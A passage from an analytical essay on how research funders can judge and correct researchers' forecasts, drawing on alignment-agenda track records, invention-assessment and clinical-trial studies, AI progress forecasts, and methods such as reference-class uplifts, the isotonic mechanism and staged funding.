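Alignment researchers may also have a special reason to give up early. Soares wrote that the field was working to a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might succeed eventually. Researchers who expect AI to arrive soon therefore risk dropping a good idea too early. For example, giving up on neural networks in 1970 would have looked sensible for decades, until they began to work well.

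These public corrections can't show how often alignment agendas fail. Most of the people in this section belong to a community that values writing about one's mistakes, and a group that changed direction without saying so would be missing from the record. Counting corrections would therefore make candid researchers look like worse forecasters than those who don't report their mistakes.

Betting on an agenda that later failed may also have been reasonable at the time. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, much of it on its new research directions. A donor who thought this work had a 5% chance of success would have been right to fund it if success was worth more than twenty times the cost, and many donors thought it was worth far more. Such a donor would have expected the work to fail, so its failure is very weak evidence that funding it was a mistake.

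This defence works only if someone recorded the low probability beforehand. Soares's "very possible" could have meant 5% or 50%. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee wrote that staff seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's chance of working out. If MIRI has recorded those estimates, publishing the ones that are safe to share would be more persuasive than describing them.

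| Forecast or goal | Made | Due | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: "very possible" to resolve enough confusion in time | 2018 | Before advanced AI | None agreed | Soares said in 2020 that the main project had "largely failed" |
| MIRI: exciting results on central problems | 2019 | "Reasonably soon" | MIRI's own judgement | Missed |
| Redwood: a story-writing system with no detectable injuries | 2021 | No date | Random and deliberate searches for failures | Missed; Redwood said so in 2022 |
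| ARC: a way to elicit an AI's hidden knowledge | 2021 | No date | No plausible counterexample | Unsolved |
| Wentworth: algorithms ready to demonstrate | 2021 | Mid-2022 | A working demonstration | Missed |
| Wentworth: a workable paradigm | 2021 | About December 2026 | None agreed | Apparently missed |
| Wentworth: better than 50% chance that the plan works in time | 2021 | Before dangerous AI | None agreed | Open; he went below 50% in 2024 |
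| OpenAI: core challenges of superintelligence alignment solved | 2023 | July 2027 | Convincing the research community | Unsolved; team closed in 2024 |
| ARIA: AI with mathematical safety guarantees | 2024 | No single date | Guarantees that hold in a real application | Open |
| Anthropic: interpretability detects most model problems | 2025 | 2027 | None agreed | Open |

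## Whether outsiders judge better than the people doing the work

Discounting researchers' forecasts about their own work helps a funder only if the funder has something better to use instead. Researchers have rarely asked insiders and outsiders about the same projects at the same time, so most of the evidence comes from studies of only one group or from questions about a whole field.

### The Canadian inventors' programme

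The best evidence for outsiders comes from the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, which assessed more than 13,000 inventions between 1976 and 2000. The inventor paid a fee, about US$185 in 1995, and an analyst with no stake in the idea spent five to seven hours on it. The analyst compared it with similar ideas in the centre's files and rated it on 37 characteristics, such as profitability and development risk. The analyst then proposed an overall grade from A (development recommended) to E (inventor strongly advised to stop). Colleagues discussed each case before agreeing on the final grade.

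*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the grades with inventors' answers in telephone surveys about whether they had ever sold their invention.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Share that sold | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Share that sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
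| D | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

In the earlier period the analysts ranked the ideas well. When an idea that sold was compared with one that did not, the one that sold had the better grade about 81% of the time. The figure for investigators forecasting their own clinical trials was 76%, but inventions probably vary more in quality than trials do, which makes them easier to rank. An inventor who gets an E may also abandon an idea that would have sold, which would make the analysts look more accurate than they were. Åstebro and Koehler cite research that estimated this effect and found it small.

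The analysts' later record is much weaker. Åstebro and Koehler write that the forecasts were still accurate because 81% of the ideas turned out as predicted, counting grades A to C as predictions of success. But predicting failure for every idea would have been right 91% of the time. When an idea that sold was paired with one that didn't, the one that sold had the better grade only about 60% of the time, not far above chance.

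A funder could have used the earlier results to turn grades into probabilities, giving 71% to an A, 24% to a B and so on. For the later ideas, those probabilities would have had a Brier score of 0.080, slightly worse than the 0.079 from giving every idea the earlier base rate of 11%. By then the analysts were giving a D to more than four fifths of the ideas, so the grades could not separate most of them. The grades still had some value, because ideas graded A to C were nearly three times as likely to sell as the rest.

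The analysts' calibration is harder to judge, because they gave grades instead of probabilities. Of the 148 ideas they graded A to C in the earlier period, 103 never sold, but a C meant only that an idea was worth pursuing for modest returns. Åstebro and Koehler used a statistical model to estimate how likely an analyst was to give an idea at least a C, and treated that probability as the analyst's forecast that the idea would sell. These forecasts were generally too high and too extreme. The method may exaggerate the error, though, because an analyst who is 90% likely to give an idea at least a C may not think it has a 90% chance of selling. The senior analyst estimated that fewer than 10% of ideas would succeed, which was close to the truth.

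In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman summarised research by Åstebro and others on the programme, and reported that 47% of the inventors who received a discouraging grade kept working on their idea. Those who continued doubled their losses on average before giving up, and inventors who scored high on a test of optimism were more likely to persist.

This is the closest the programme comes to comparing insiders' judgment with outsiders', and the outsiders mostly judged better. Of the 411 ideas that analysts graded D or E in the earlier period, 15 sold. The median return was −28.5% on the D ideas that reached the market and 26% on ideas graded A or B. But a median can fail to reflect a rare large success, which matters more for research agendas, where one breakthrough may outweigh hundreds of failures.

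The analysts were also weakest on the ideas that most resemble research agendas, those with unpredictable demand or risky development. Åstebro and Koehler found that about 4% of these ideas sold, compared with 15% of the rest, and that the analysts were worse at predicting which of them would sell. The analysts lowered their expectations for these ideas, but not by enough.

Outsiders can judge poorly even when they have expertise and money at stake. Åstebro and Koehler describe a study by Zacharakis and Meyer of 51 experienced venture capitalists judging early-stage businesses. Their average accuracy ranged from 17% to 40%, while a simple model that gave every factor equal weight was right 60% of the time.

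### Experts on other people's cancer research

Experts judging cancer studies they did not run have done worse than the Canadian analysts. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked cancer researchers to predict the results of the first six studies in a project to repeat published laboratory experiments. On average, the researchers gave a repeat a 75% chance of again finding a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance of finding one of similar size. Results were available for five of the repeats, and none met either standard.

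If the forecasts for those five also averaged 75%, their Brier score for statistical significance can't have been better than 0.75², or about 0.56. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasters were not judging their own experiments, so a personal stake can't fully explain their optimism. They may have trusted their field's published literature too much. More highly cited researchers were more accurate, but those with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate. The finding about expertise fits the idea that people are more optimistic about subjects they are close to, although five experiments are very few and may have failed for related reasons.

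For *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists to forecast five ongoing trials each in the type of cancer they specialised in. About 40% of the trials turned out positive, so anyone who knew that rate in advance and forecast it for every trial would have had a Brier score of 0.24. In a later paper from the same group, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues write that earlier research suggests experts have "no ability to predict which treatments will vindicate their promise".

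Investigators may know something about their own trials that outsiders don't, but comparing this result with the investigators' 76% doesn't establish that, because the two groups judged different trials. The oncologists judged only randomised cancer trials, while the investigators' trials were mostly about other diseases and ranged from early safety tests to large late trials, which are easier to tell apart. Asking both groups about the same hundred trials would settle the question and would not be expensive.

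### Forecasts of AI progress

Outsiders have recently predicted AI progress less accurately than insiders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

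In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for this. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

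Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits the rule, since it took more than twice as long to come true as he said. The leaders predicted the direction more accurately than anyone else, but their dates are a poor basis for a budget.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* offers a cleaner comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. It covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, and 38 of the tournament's questions now have answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results.

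| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

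Both groups were too pessimistic, but the experts gave what happened about two and a half times as much probability on average.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had been more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow. Over all the questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

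Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions that Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting site Metaculus to run. The site's combined forecasts showed no overall bias, as they were too low for scores on AI tests but too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were only slightly better than chance, even though forecasters could win prize money. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so this record covers a period of slower AI progress than Todd's does.

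Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two AI tests, including FrontierMath, too low for two others and too high for one. They expected the three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the true figure. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

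Superforecasters are no longer more pessimistic than experts about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so both forecasts were probably too low again. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years sooner than experts did.

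### A whole field and one approach

These AI forecasts are mostly about what anyone in the field would achieve. A forecast of the best score on FrontierMath, for example, can come true through any company's work, using any method. Researchers judging their own agenda face a narrower question, because a rival's success with a different method does not count.

Company leaders' good record of forecasting AI as a whole can't show that they judge their own approaches well. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one will solve it is about 89%. A founder who gives the field a 90% chance and their own team 60% is almost exactly right about the field but badly overconfident about the team. During the months that Todd scored, Isomorphic Labs missed its date for testing AI-designed drugs in people, even though AI in general advanced faster than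 most people expected.

Leaders also see models months before the public does, an advantage that has little to do with judgement. Their predictions for the next six months may partly describe something their staff have already built. Outsiders would be wise to take this private information into account, but it should help much less with a question about the next ten years.

Inside knowledge can also make researchers too pessimistic, as when Coulom expected computer Go to progress much more slowly than it did. A forecaster who followed several approaches might have done better than a specialist in any one of them.

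### One fast period

Many successful forecasts about AI can be little evidence of good judgment. If faster training raises the scores on four tests at once, a person who expected rapid progress is right four times for one reason, and would have been wrong four times if progress had been slow.

Two surveys of AI researchers show how much the accuracy of their forecasts depends on the period. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares the answers of 352 researchers in 2016 with those of a similar group in 2022. Both groups predicted when AI would reach the same 32 milestones, such as writing a good high school history essay. By Alexander's count, the 2016 group predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 group's predictions were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached. Eight of the nine fell outside the range the group had been 90% sure of, and AI had already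 reached some of them when the group answered.

Researchers can't have lost so much skill in six years. Alexander suggests that people tend to give a waiting time that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the date fixed and keeping the waiting time fixed. This habit did no visible harm in 2016, but by 2022 the tasks that sounded five years away were only months away or already done.

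In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews, who now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, recalls dismissing warnings about powerful AI in 2015. He argues that, after the recent boom, the people who gave those warnings have earned more trust. They staked their careers on their views, and several have since forecast the near future well, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But Matthews remembers them because they turned out to be right, and he mentions the Extropians, earlier futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. Simon and Minsky also expected powerful AI and staked their careers on it, and anyone who trusted their dates would have expected it decades too early.

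Tournament participants who forecast short-term questions well did not share any particular view of long-term risks, so their accuracy did not help to decide who was right about them. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Todd attributes many of his errors to giving the new, faster trend in AI too little weight. Extending that trend would have worked well, but nobody could be sure in early 2025 that it would last.

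Eighteen months of AI progress refute the claim that insiders always promise too much, but that is too short a period to show that insiders forecast better than outsiders, even about AI.

### Language models as outside forecasters

Language models have recently made outside forecasts far cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. In a contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

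Alexander's main concern is how far this skill extends to unusual questions, including the conditional ones that funders often have to ask.

The tests closest to judging research used language models that are now old. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists and language models two versions of a study's summary, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the scientists. But the studies were already finished, and a summary's description of the methods may hint at the result.

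In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues studied a question closer to the one funders face. They asked which of two ideas for improving an AI system would score higher on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, their system, trained on about 6,000 earlier comparisons, was right 64% of the time. Human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Leading models without that training also did no better than chance.

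Its advantage therefore came largely from having many similar cases with known results. No such collection exists for fusion reactors or theories of abstraction. Even in AI, choosing the better of two finished ideas is much easier than deciding whether a ten-year programme will reach its goal. The papers also came from conferences, which reject many ideas that failed, so the pairs left out many of the failures a funder has to avoid.

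### Where outsiders have enough to go on

Outside forecasts work best on short-term questions that resemble many earlier ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

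A large number of past cases gives outsiders a base rate, but does not by itself enable them to rank new projects. Cancer trials are plentiful and anyone can look up their success rate, yet specialists could not tell which ones would succeed. The Canadian analysts had more to work with, because inventors gave them sketches, patent applications and test reports. Outsiders can also often see why an invention will fail to sell, such as an obvious technical flaw or a rival product already in the shops, whereas the biological reasons a drug fails are usually unknown until the trial is over.

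Sometimes insiders have the relevant evidence and do not release it, as with Helion and MIRI. In such cases, an outsider's low estimate of the chance of success may be little more than the base rate for ambitious projects, and is best treated as that. If a founder says that unpublished results justify a much higher estimate, a funder can ask to see them or pay an independent expert to review them.

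Outsiders can also be more useful in judging an agenda's next step than its final goal, as the National Ignition Facility's reviewers were. Funders can check forecasts about the next step soon enough to learn which outsiders are worth asking again.

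## Corrections funders can apply and how well they have worked

A funder who has no better forecaster than the applicant can still correct the applicant's forecast. Funders and researchers have tried several corrections, but they have tested few of them fairly, by applying the correction to new projects and comparing the results with those of similar projects judged without it.

### Adjusting forecasts by past errors

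The simplest correction is to measure how much too high past forecasts were and lower new ones to match. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points breaks down near the bottom of the scale, where 10% less 20 points would be negative. A common alternative is to work with *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If *p̄* is the average past forecast and *q* is the share of those projects that succeeded, then

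$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{stated odds}\times\frac{q/(1-q)}{\bar p/(1-\bar p)}$$

Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm, so statisticians call this a shift in log-odds. The averages from the clinical trial survey by Benjamin and colleagues give a different correction for each kind of forecast.

| Event | Mean forecast | Actual frequency | Multiply the odds by | A stated 80% becomes |
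|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.20 | 45% |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.06 | 19% |

For a positive result, the mean forecast has odds of 1.48 and the actual frequency has odds of 0.76. A funder can correct a forecast by multiplying its odds by the ratio of actual to forecast odds, 0.52, which lowers an 80% forecast (odds of 4) to 67% (odds of about 2.07). A funder who applied one discount to all three kinds of forecast would badly misjudge at least one.

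This is an average shift from one sample, too crude to use as a conversion table. The long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 53%, so the corrected figure for a stated 80% could be anywhere from 58% to 75%. The formula also assumes that everyone errs in the same way. Benjamin and colleagues found that investigators who were extremely pessimistic about recruitment or timing made better forecasts than those who gave moderate answers. Yet the formula would cut a stated 10% chance of finishing on time to less than 1%.

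A funder who has the individual forecasts can also estimate how well the differences between them predict outcomes. The funder multiplies the log-odds by a factor *b* before shifting them. If *b* is less than 1, the corrected forecasts move closer together, and if it is 0, they all equal the base rate. The investigators could hardly tell which trials would finish on time, so *b* for timing would be close to 0. Stated forecasts of 80% and 50% would then both become about 13%.

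Benjamin and colleagues recommend that ethics committees and grant reviewers press highly confident investigators for evidence, such as a feasibility study. They also cite a study of neurology trials that did not find co-investigators more optimistic about a treatment than independent experts were. If independent experts are often at least as optimistic as investigators, a funder who discounts only the applicants' figures will leave much of the error uncorrected.

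The survey can't show how applicants would react to a discount, because the investigators who answered it had nothing to gain from a high answer. Applicants who expect a funder to halve their stated odds can double them first.

### Reference classes and official uplifts

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster takes a group of similar finished projects, calculates how far each one overran, and uses the spread of overruns to predict the new project's cost or duration. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, describes a version for roads. Planners rank comparable roads by cost and take the figure that only one road in ten exceeded.

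An early use of the method in Edinburgh raised the cost estimate, but not by enough. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line expected it to cost about £320 million, including a margin for surprises. Using the overruns on earlier rail projects, consultants calculated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. Its route had changed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and a budget with an 80% chance of being enough should still be exceeded one time in five.

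Officials who lack a suitable reference class can use the ready-made percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past British projects.

| Type of project | Starting addition to cost | Starting addition to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard building | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard building | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
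| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment, software and "leading edge" projects | 200% | 54% |

These are average past overruns, measured from the outline business case, so an earlier estimate may need a larger addition. Planners can reduce the addition by showing that they have dealt with known causes of overruns. In the Treasury's example, the estimate for a specialist hospital is first raised from £100 million to £151 million. The planners have dealt with about 24% of the expected overrun by hiring a proven contractor, reusing a successful design, surveying the site and taking other steps, so the figure falls to £139 million. The guidance says someone independent should verify such steps, since planners who were too optimistic about the cost may also be too optimistic about how well they have managed the risks.

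The addition for leading-edge projects triples the estimated cost. That would have covered all or nearly all of the National Ignition Facility's overrun, but not ITER's, whose estimated cost had quadrupled by 2017, or Cyc's, which took almost six times the predicted effort. The 54% addition for time looks less adequate, because it would have covered the National Ignition Facility's seven-year delay only if its builders had planned to take at least 13 years.

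The table also has no figures for benefits that fall short of forecasts, because Mott MacDonald lacked the data, and this gap is more serious for research. The Treasury suggests asking how far the benefits could fall before the proposal stopped being worthwhile, and how likely that is. This is a sensible question, but to answer it the funder has to rely on the forecast that needed correcting.

The 2026 guide tells public bodies to measure their own past forecasting errors and to use the generic percentages only if they have no such record. It also says the approving authority should normally keep the extra money in reserve instead of giving it to the project. This can save money and also makes the method easier to test. A team given a bigger budget may spend all of it, which would make the corrected estimate look accurate even if the project could have cost less.

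Novel research rarely has an obvious reference class, and two defensible choices can lead to opposite funding decisions. Suppose a founder has a new idea for a treatment and a molecule almost ready for human trials, and success would be worth ten times the cost. About 5% of papers that promised a new treatment led to a licensed product within roughly two decades, and at that rate the project would be worth half its cost. Between 8% and 14% of drugs entering phase 1 are approved, and at the top of that range the project would be worth 1.4 times its cost.

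A funder can at least calculate base rates for several reference classes and see whether the decision changes. Dividing the agenda into parts also helps, because constructing a building, hiring staff and recruiting patients have plenty of precedents even when the scientific idea has none. The trial investigators' forecasts were worst on these practical matters, so base rates can correct a large part of the error without settling whether the idea is right.

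### Rankings instead of probabilities

Machine learning authors ranked their own papers more accurately than their stated probabilities would suggest. A funder could therefore ask each applicant to rank several of their own proposals. But applicants may have a reason to lie if their funding depends on the ranking. The statistician Weijie Su proposed the *isotonic mechanism* to address this problem in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021).

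An author ranks their papers from best to worst, and reviewers score them as usual. The conference then replaces the review scores *y* with the closest set of scores *r* that agrees with the author's ranking:

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i (y_i-r_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n$$

Suppose an author ranks three of their own papers from best to worst, and reviewers score them 5, 7 and 3 in that order. The first two scores contradict the ranking, so the conference replaces both with their average, and the scores become 6, 6 and 3. If the papers really deserved 6.5, 6 and 3, the total squared error falls from 3.25 to 0.25. The scores still add up to 15, so the author can't raise the total by changing the order.

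Su proved that honest ranking is an author's best strategy under certain conditions. One is that the author knows the true order. Another is that the author's *utility*, the value they place on a score, is convex, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much to them as the one before. A false ranking contradicts the reviewers' scores more often, which leads to more averaging and pulls the scores together. Authors with convex utility, such as those hoping for a prize, prefer spread-out scores because they gain more from a very high score than they lose from a low one.

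Under this mechanism, an author who just wants as many papers accepted as possible can gain by ranking them dishonestly. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example with three papers of quality 2, −1 and −1, at a conference that accepts papers scoring at least 0. If the author ranks them honestly and reviewers score them correctly, the conference accepts only the best one. If the author ranks the best paper last, the mechanism averages all three scores to 0 and the conference accepts all three papers.

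Most funders also have a cut-off, so applicants with one strong proposal and two weak ones would face the same temptation. A funder could largely remove it by funding at most one proposal per applicant. Only the highest adjusted score would then matter, and the applicant in the example would get a top score of 2 by being honest but 0 by lying. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) studies a similar arrangement where a conference considers a limited number of each author's papers for an award. A later version of Su's paper, *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2022), suggests offering extra rewards for high scores to make authors' utility closer to convex.

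The main test used the rankings collected at ICML in 2023. Su and colleagues found that the adjustment made review scores significantly more accurate, and that the improvement grew with the number of papers an author had submitted. "Accurate" here means closer to the average score a paper would get from many reviewers, not whether the research later proved useful. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) notes that the conference did not use the adjusted scores to make decisions. Authors therefore had little reason to lie, and the experiment can't show whether they would have stayed honest if the scores had affected decisions. Su had suggested trying the mechanism on a randomly selected group of authors, which would be a much better test.

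The mechanism has other drawbacks. If a reviewer scores an author's favourite paper harshly, the adjustment can also lower the score of the author's second choice, which that reviewer never read. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to commentators on the ICML experiment, responds to the concern that prolific authors benefit more. It proposes using the adjusted scores mainly to show senior reviewers which papers deserve a second look. For a funder, the biggest limitation is that a founder with one agenda has nothing to rank it against. The funder could still ask the founder which of the agenda's planned experiments is most likely to work.

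### Staged money and stopping rules

Funders can rely less on the first forecast by releasing money in stages. Suppose an agenda costs £100 million and has a 10% chance of success, so each success costs £1 billion on average. If the funder reviews each agenda after spending the first £10 million of its budget, and stops three quarters of those that would fail and none that would succeed, the average cost of a success falls to about £390 million. If the funder also stopped three in ten of the agendas that would succeed, the average would be about £520 million. An imperfect stopping rule can therefore be much better than none, provided the funder has other agendas to spend the savings on.

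The funder should write the rule for stopping a project before work starts, because people are reluctant to stop once committed. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, examined more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies began between 1985 and 2019. The average phase finished nearly a year late. Companies normally ended 31% of projects after a phase. An unexpectedly long delay (one standard deviation longer) lowered that share by about 4 percentage points, as companies that had waited longer and spent more were less willing to give up.

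A delay could be a good sign, for example if researchers took extra time to find the right dose. Guenzel and Liu therefore looked at delays that occurred for reasons unrelated to the drug, because the hospitals running the trials had become busier. The effect was about the same size. It was twice as large when the chief executive from the start of the phase was still in charge at the end. Delayed projects also crowded out new ones, although the extra persistence helped some drugs for neglected diseases reach patients.

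Companies with only one or two drugs seem to have a stronger version of this problem. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004), a study of 235 cancer drugs, small companies without an approved drug moved 61% of their drugs from phase 1 to phase 2 within two years, compared with 45% at established companies. But tumours shrank in only 6% of the small companies' phase 2 patients, half the rate at established companies. Small companies with plenty of cash moved 76% of their drugs into phase 2, and only one of those 31 drugs went on to phase 3.

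Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that phase 2 succeeds, *X* the value of success, *I* the cost of the trial and *A* the value of the drug if the company abandons it. A manager will continue if

$$pX-I+b\ \ge\ A$$

where *b* is what the manager personally gains from keeping the project alive. If success is worth $200 million and has a 10% chance, a trial costing $23.5 million loses $3.5 million on average, but a manager whose *b* is larger than that will run it anyway. Guedj and Scharfstein note that *b* could also stand for over-optimism, so their data can't separate a manager who believes in the drug from one who needs a job. Cash-rich companies may also have chosen riskier drugs. Still, the results are a good reason not to give a founder ten years' money at once.

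The drug company AstraZeneca made the best-known attempt to fix the problem. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) describes a 2011 staff review of the company's projects from 2005 to 2010. Staff found that an unusually high share of drugs had passed phase 1 but failed in phase 2. Managers had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, so teams pushed forward anything that met the minimum standard. One project had seven back-up molecules, and all failed for the same safety reason.

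The teams often knew, or at least said afterwards, that the case for their drug was weak. Among projects that ended because the drug did not work, 40% had lacked a well-tested animal model or good evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. Some of this may be hindsight, since people can easily remember having doubts after a drug fails. Of the phase 2 projects whose target had a known genetic link to the disease, only 27% failed.

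AstraZeneca required teams to justify each drug's target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential, and encouraged them to look for reasons to stop. The share of candidate drugs that reached the end of phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The industry average was 6%, according to PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018).

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. PharmaTimes points out that the company was studying far fewer molecules, while the number entering phase 3 stayed the same. A company that goes from four successes in 100 molecules to four in 21 raises its success rate from 4% to 19% without producing any more medicines, though it would still save a lot of money. If the company had dropped molecules at random, the rate would not have changed, so its managers must either have recognised some of the bad ones or moved away from difficult kinds of project.

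The second explanation may account for part of the rise, because BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional drug types. According to the article, novel biology would be a more telling test, and it is also closer to a new research agenda. Drugs also usually take longer than four years to get from selection to the end of phase 3, so many of those that finished in 2012–2016 must have started under the old rules. And a company that reforms after an unusually bad period will often improve anyway.

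Strict rules can also stop good projects. PharmaTimes cites research suggesting that luck played some part in 24% of the drugs then on the market, and raises the concern that more selective companies will have fewer lucky accidents. A rule requiring steady progress would have ended work on neural networks and gene therapy well before they succeeded.

Funders also need to back a stopping rule with the right incentives. In The Medicine Maker, Dennis Lendrem recalls a meeting about whether to apply for permission to test a drug in people without first running another safety study. One argument against the study was that it might produce more bad news, and the company had a yearly quota of applications to meet. BioSpace's *Getting “Good Kills”* quotes Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK: "If you reward progression, you will get progression." A funder who pays a bonus for each milestone will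 have the same problem. It may work better to promise that researchers who report a clear failure can apply for money for their next idea.

### Scoring funders' own forecasts

Funders can write down forecasts about their grants, with probabilities and dates, and check them later. Staff at Open Philanthropy have done this with predictions such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false.

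The staff were well calibrated overall. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of these. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to every prediction.

Prieto puts the discrimination term for the grantmakers' forecasts at 0.037, which leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. For the clinical investigators' forecasts of their primary results, discrimination was about 0.06 and miscalibration about 0.064. The grantmakers were much better calibrated than the investigators but somewhat worse at telling successes from failures. This is not a fair comparison because the two groups answered different questions, but the pattern is what one would expect if distance from the work reduces both bias and knowledge.

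Prieto reports Luke Muehlhauser's explanation that people can become well calibrated by learning the limits of their knowledge, whereas discrimination requires studying each case. Most of the predictions took seconds or minutes to make, and Prieto was unsure whether spending longer on them would be worthwhile.

The person who made a prediction usually also decided whether it had come true. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Staff also chose what to predict and may have avoided long-range questions that seemed hopeless to predict, which could explain why longer-range forecasts were no less accurate than shorter-range ones. The record shows how accurate the predictions were, but without a comparison to staff who made no forecasts, it doesn't show whether writing predictions down led to better grants.

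*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), by the global health grant recommender GiveWell, covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made from 2021 to 2023. Events that staff thought likely happened slightly less often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often. Staff also found that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timing. In one case, they forecast what their own cost-effectiveness estimate for a water programme would be by April 2023, but lacked the new data to update it by then. GiveWell has since put some of its forecasts on Metaculus, which offered prizes with other contributors for insightful comments.

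These forecasting records mostly cover milestones within a few years, such as whether a grantee will hire someone. A funder could predict such milestones well without knowing whether an agenda will reach its final goal. But short-term forecasts produce a track record soon enough to be useful, and a funder could ask applicants to make them too.

### Which decision the correction is for

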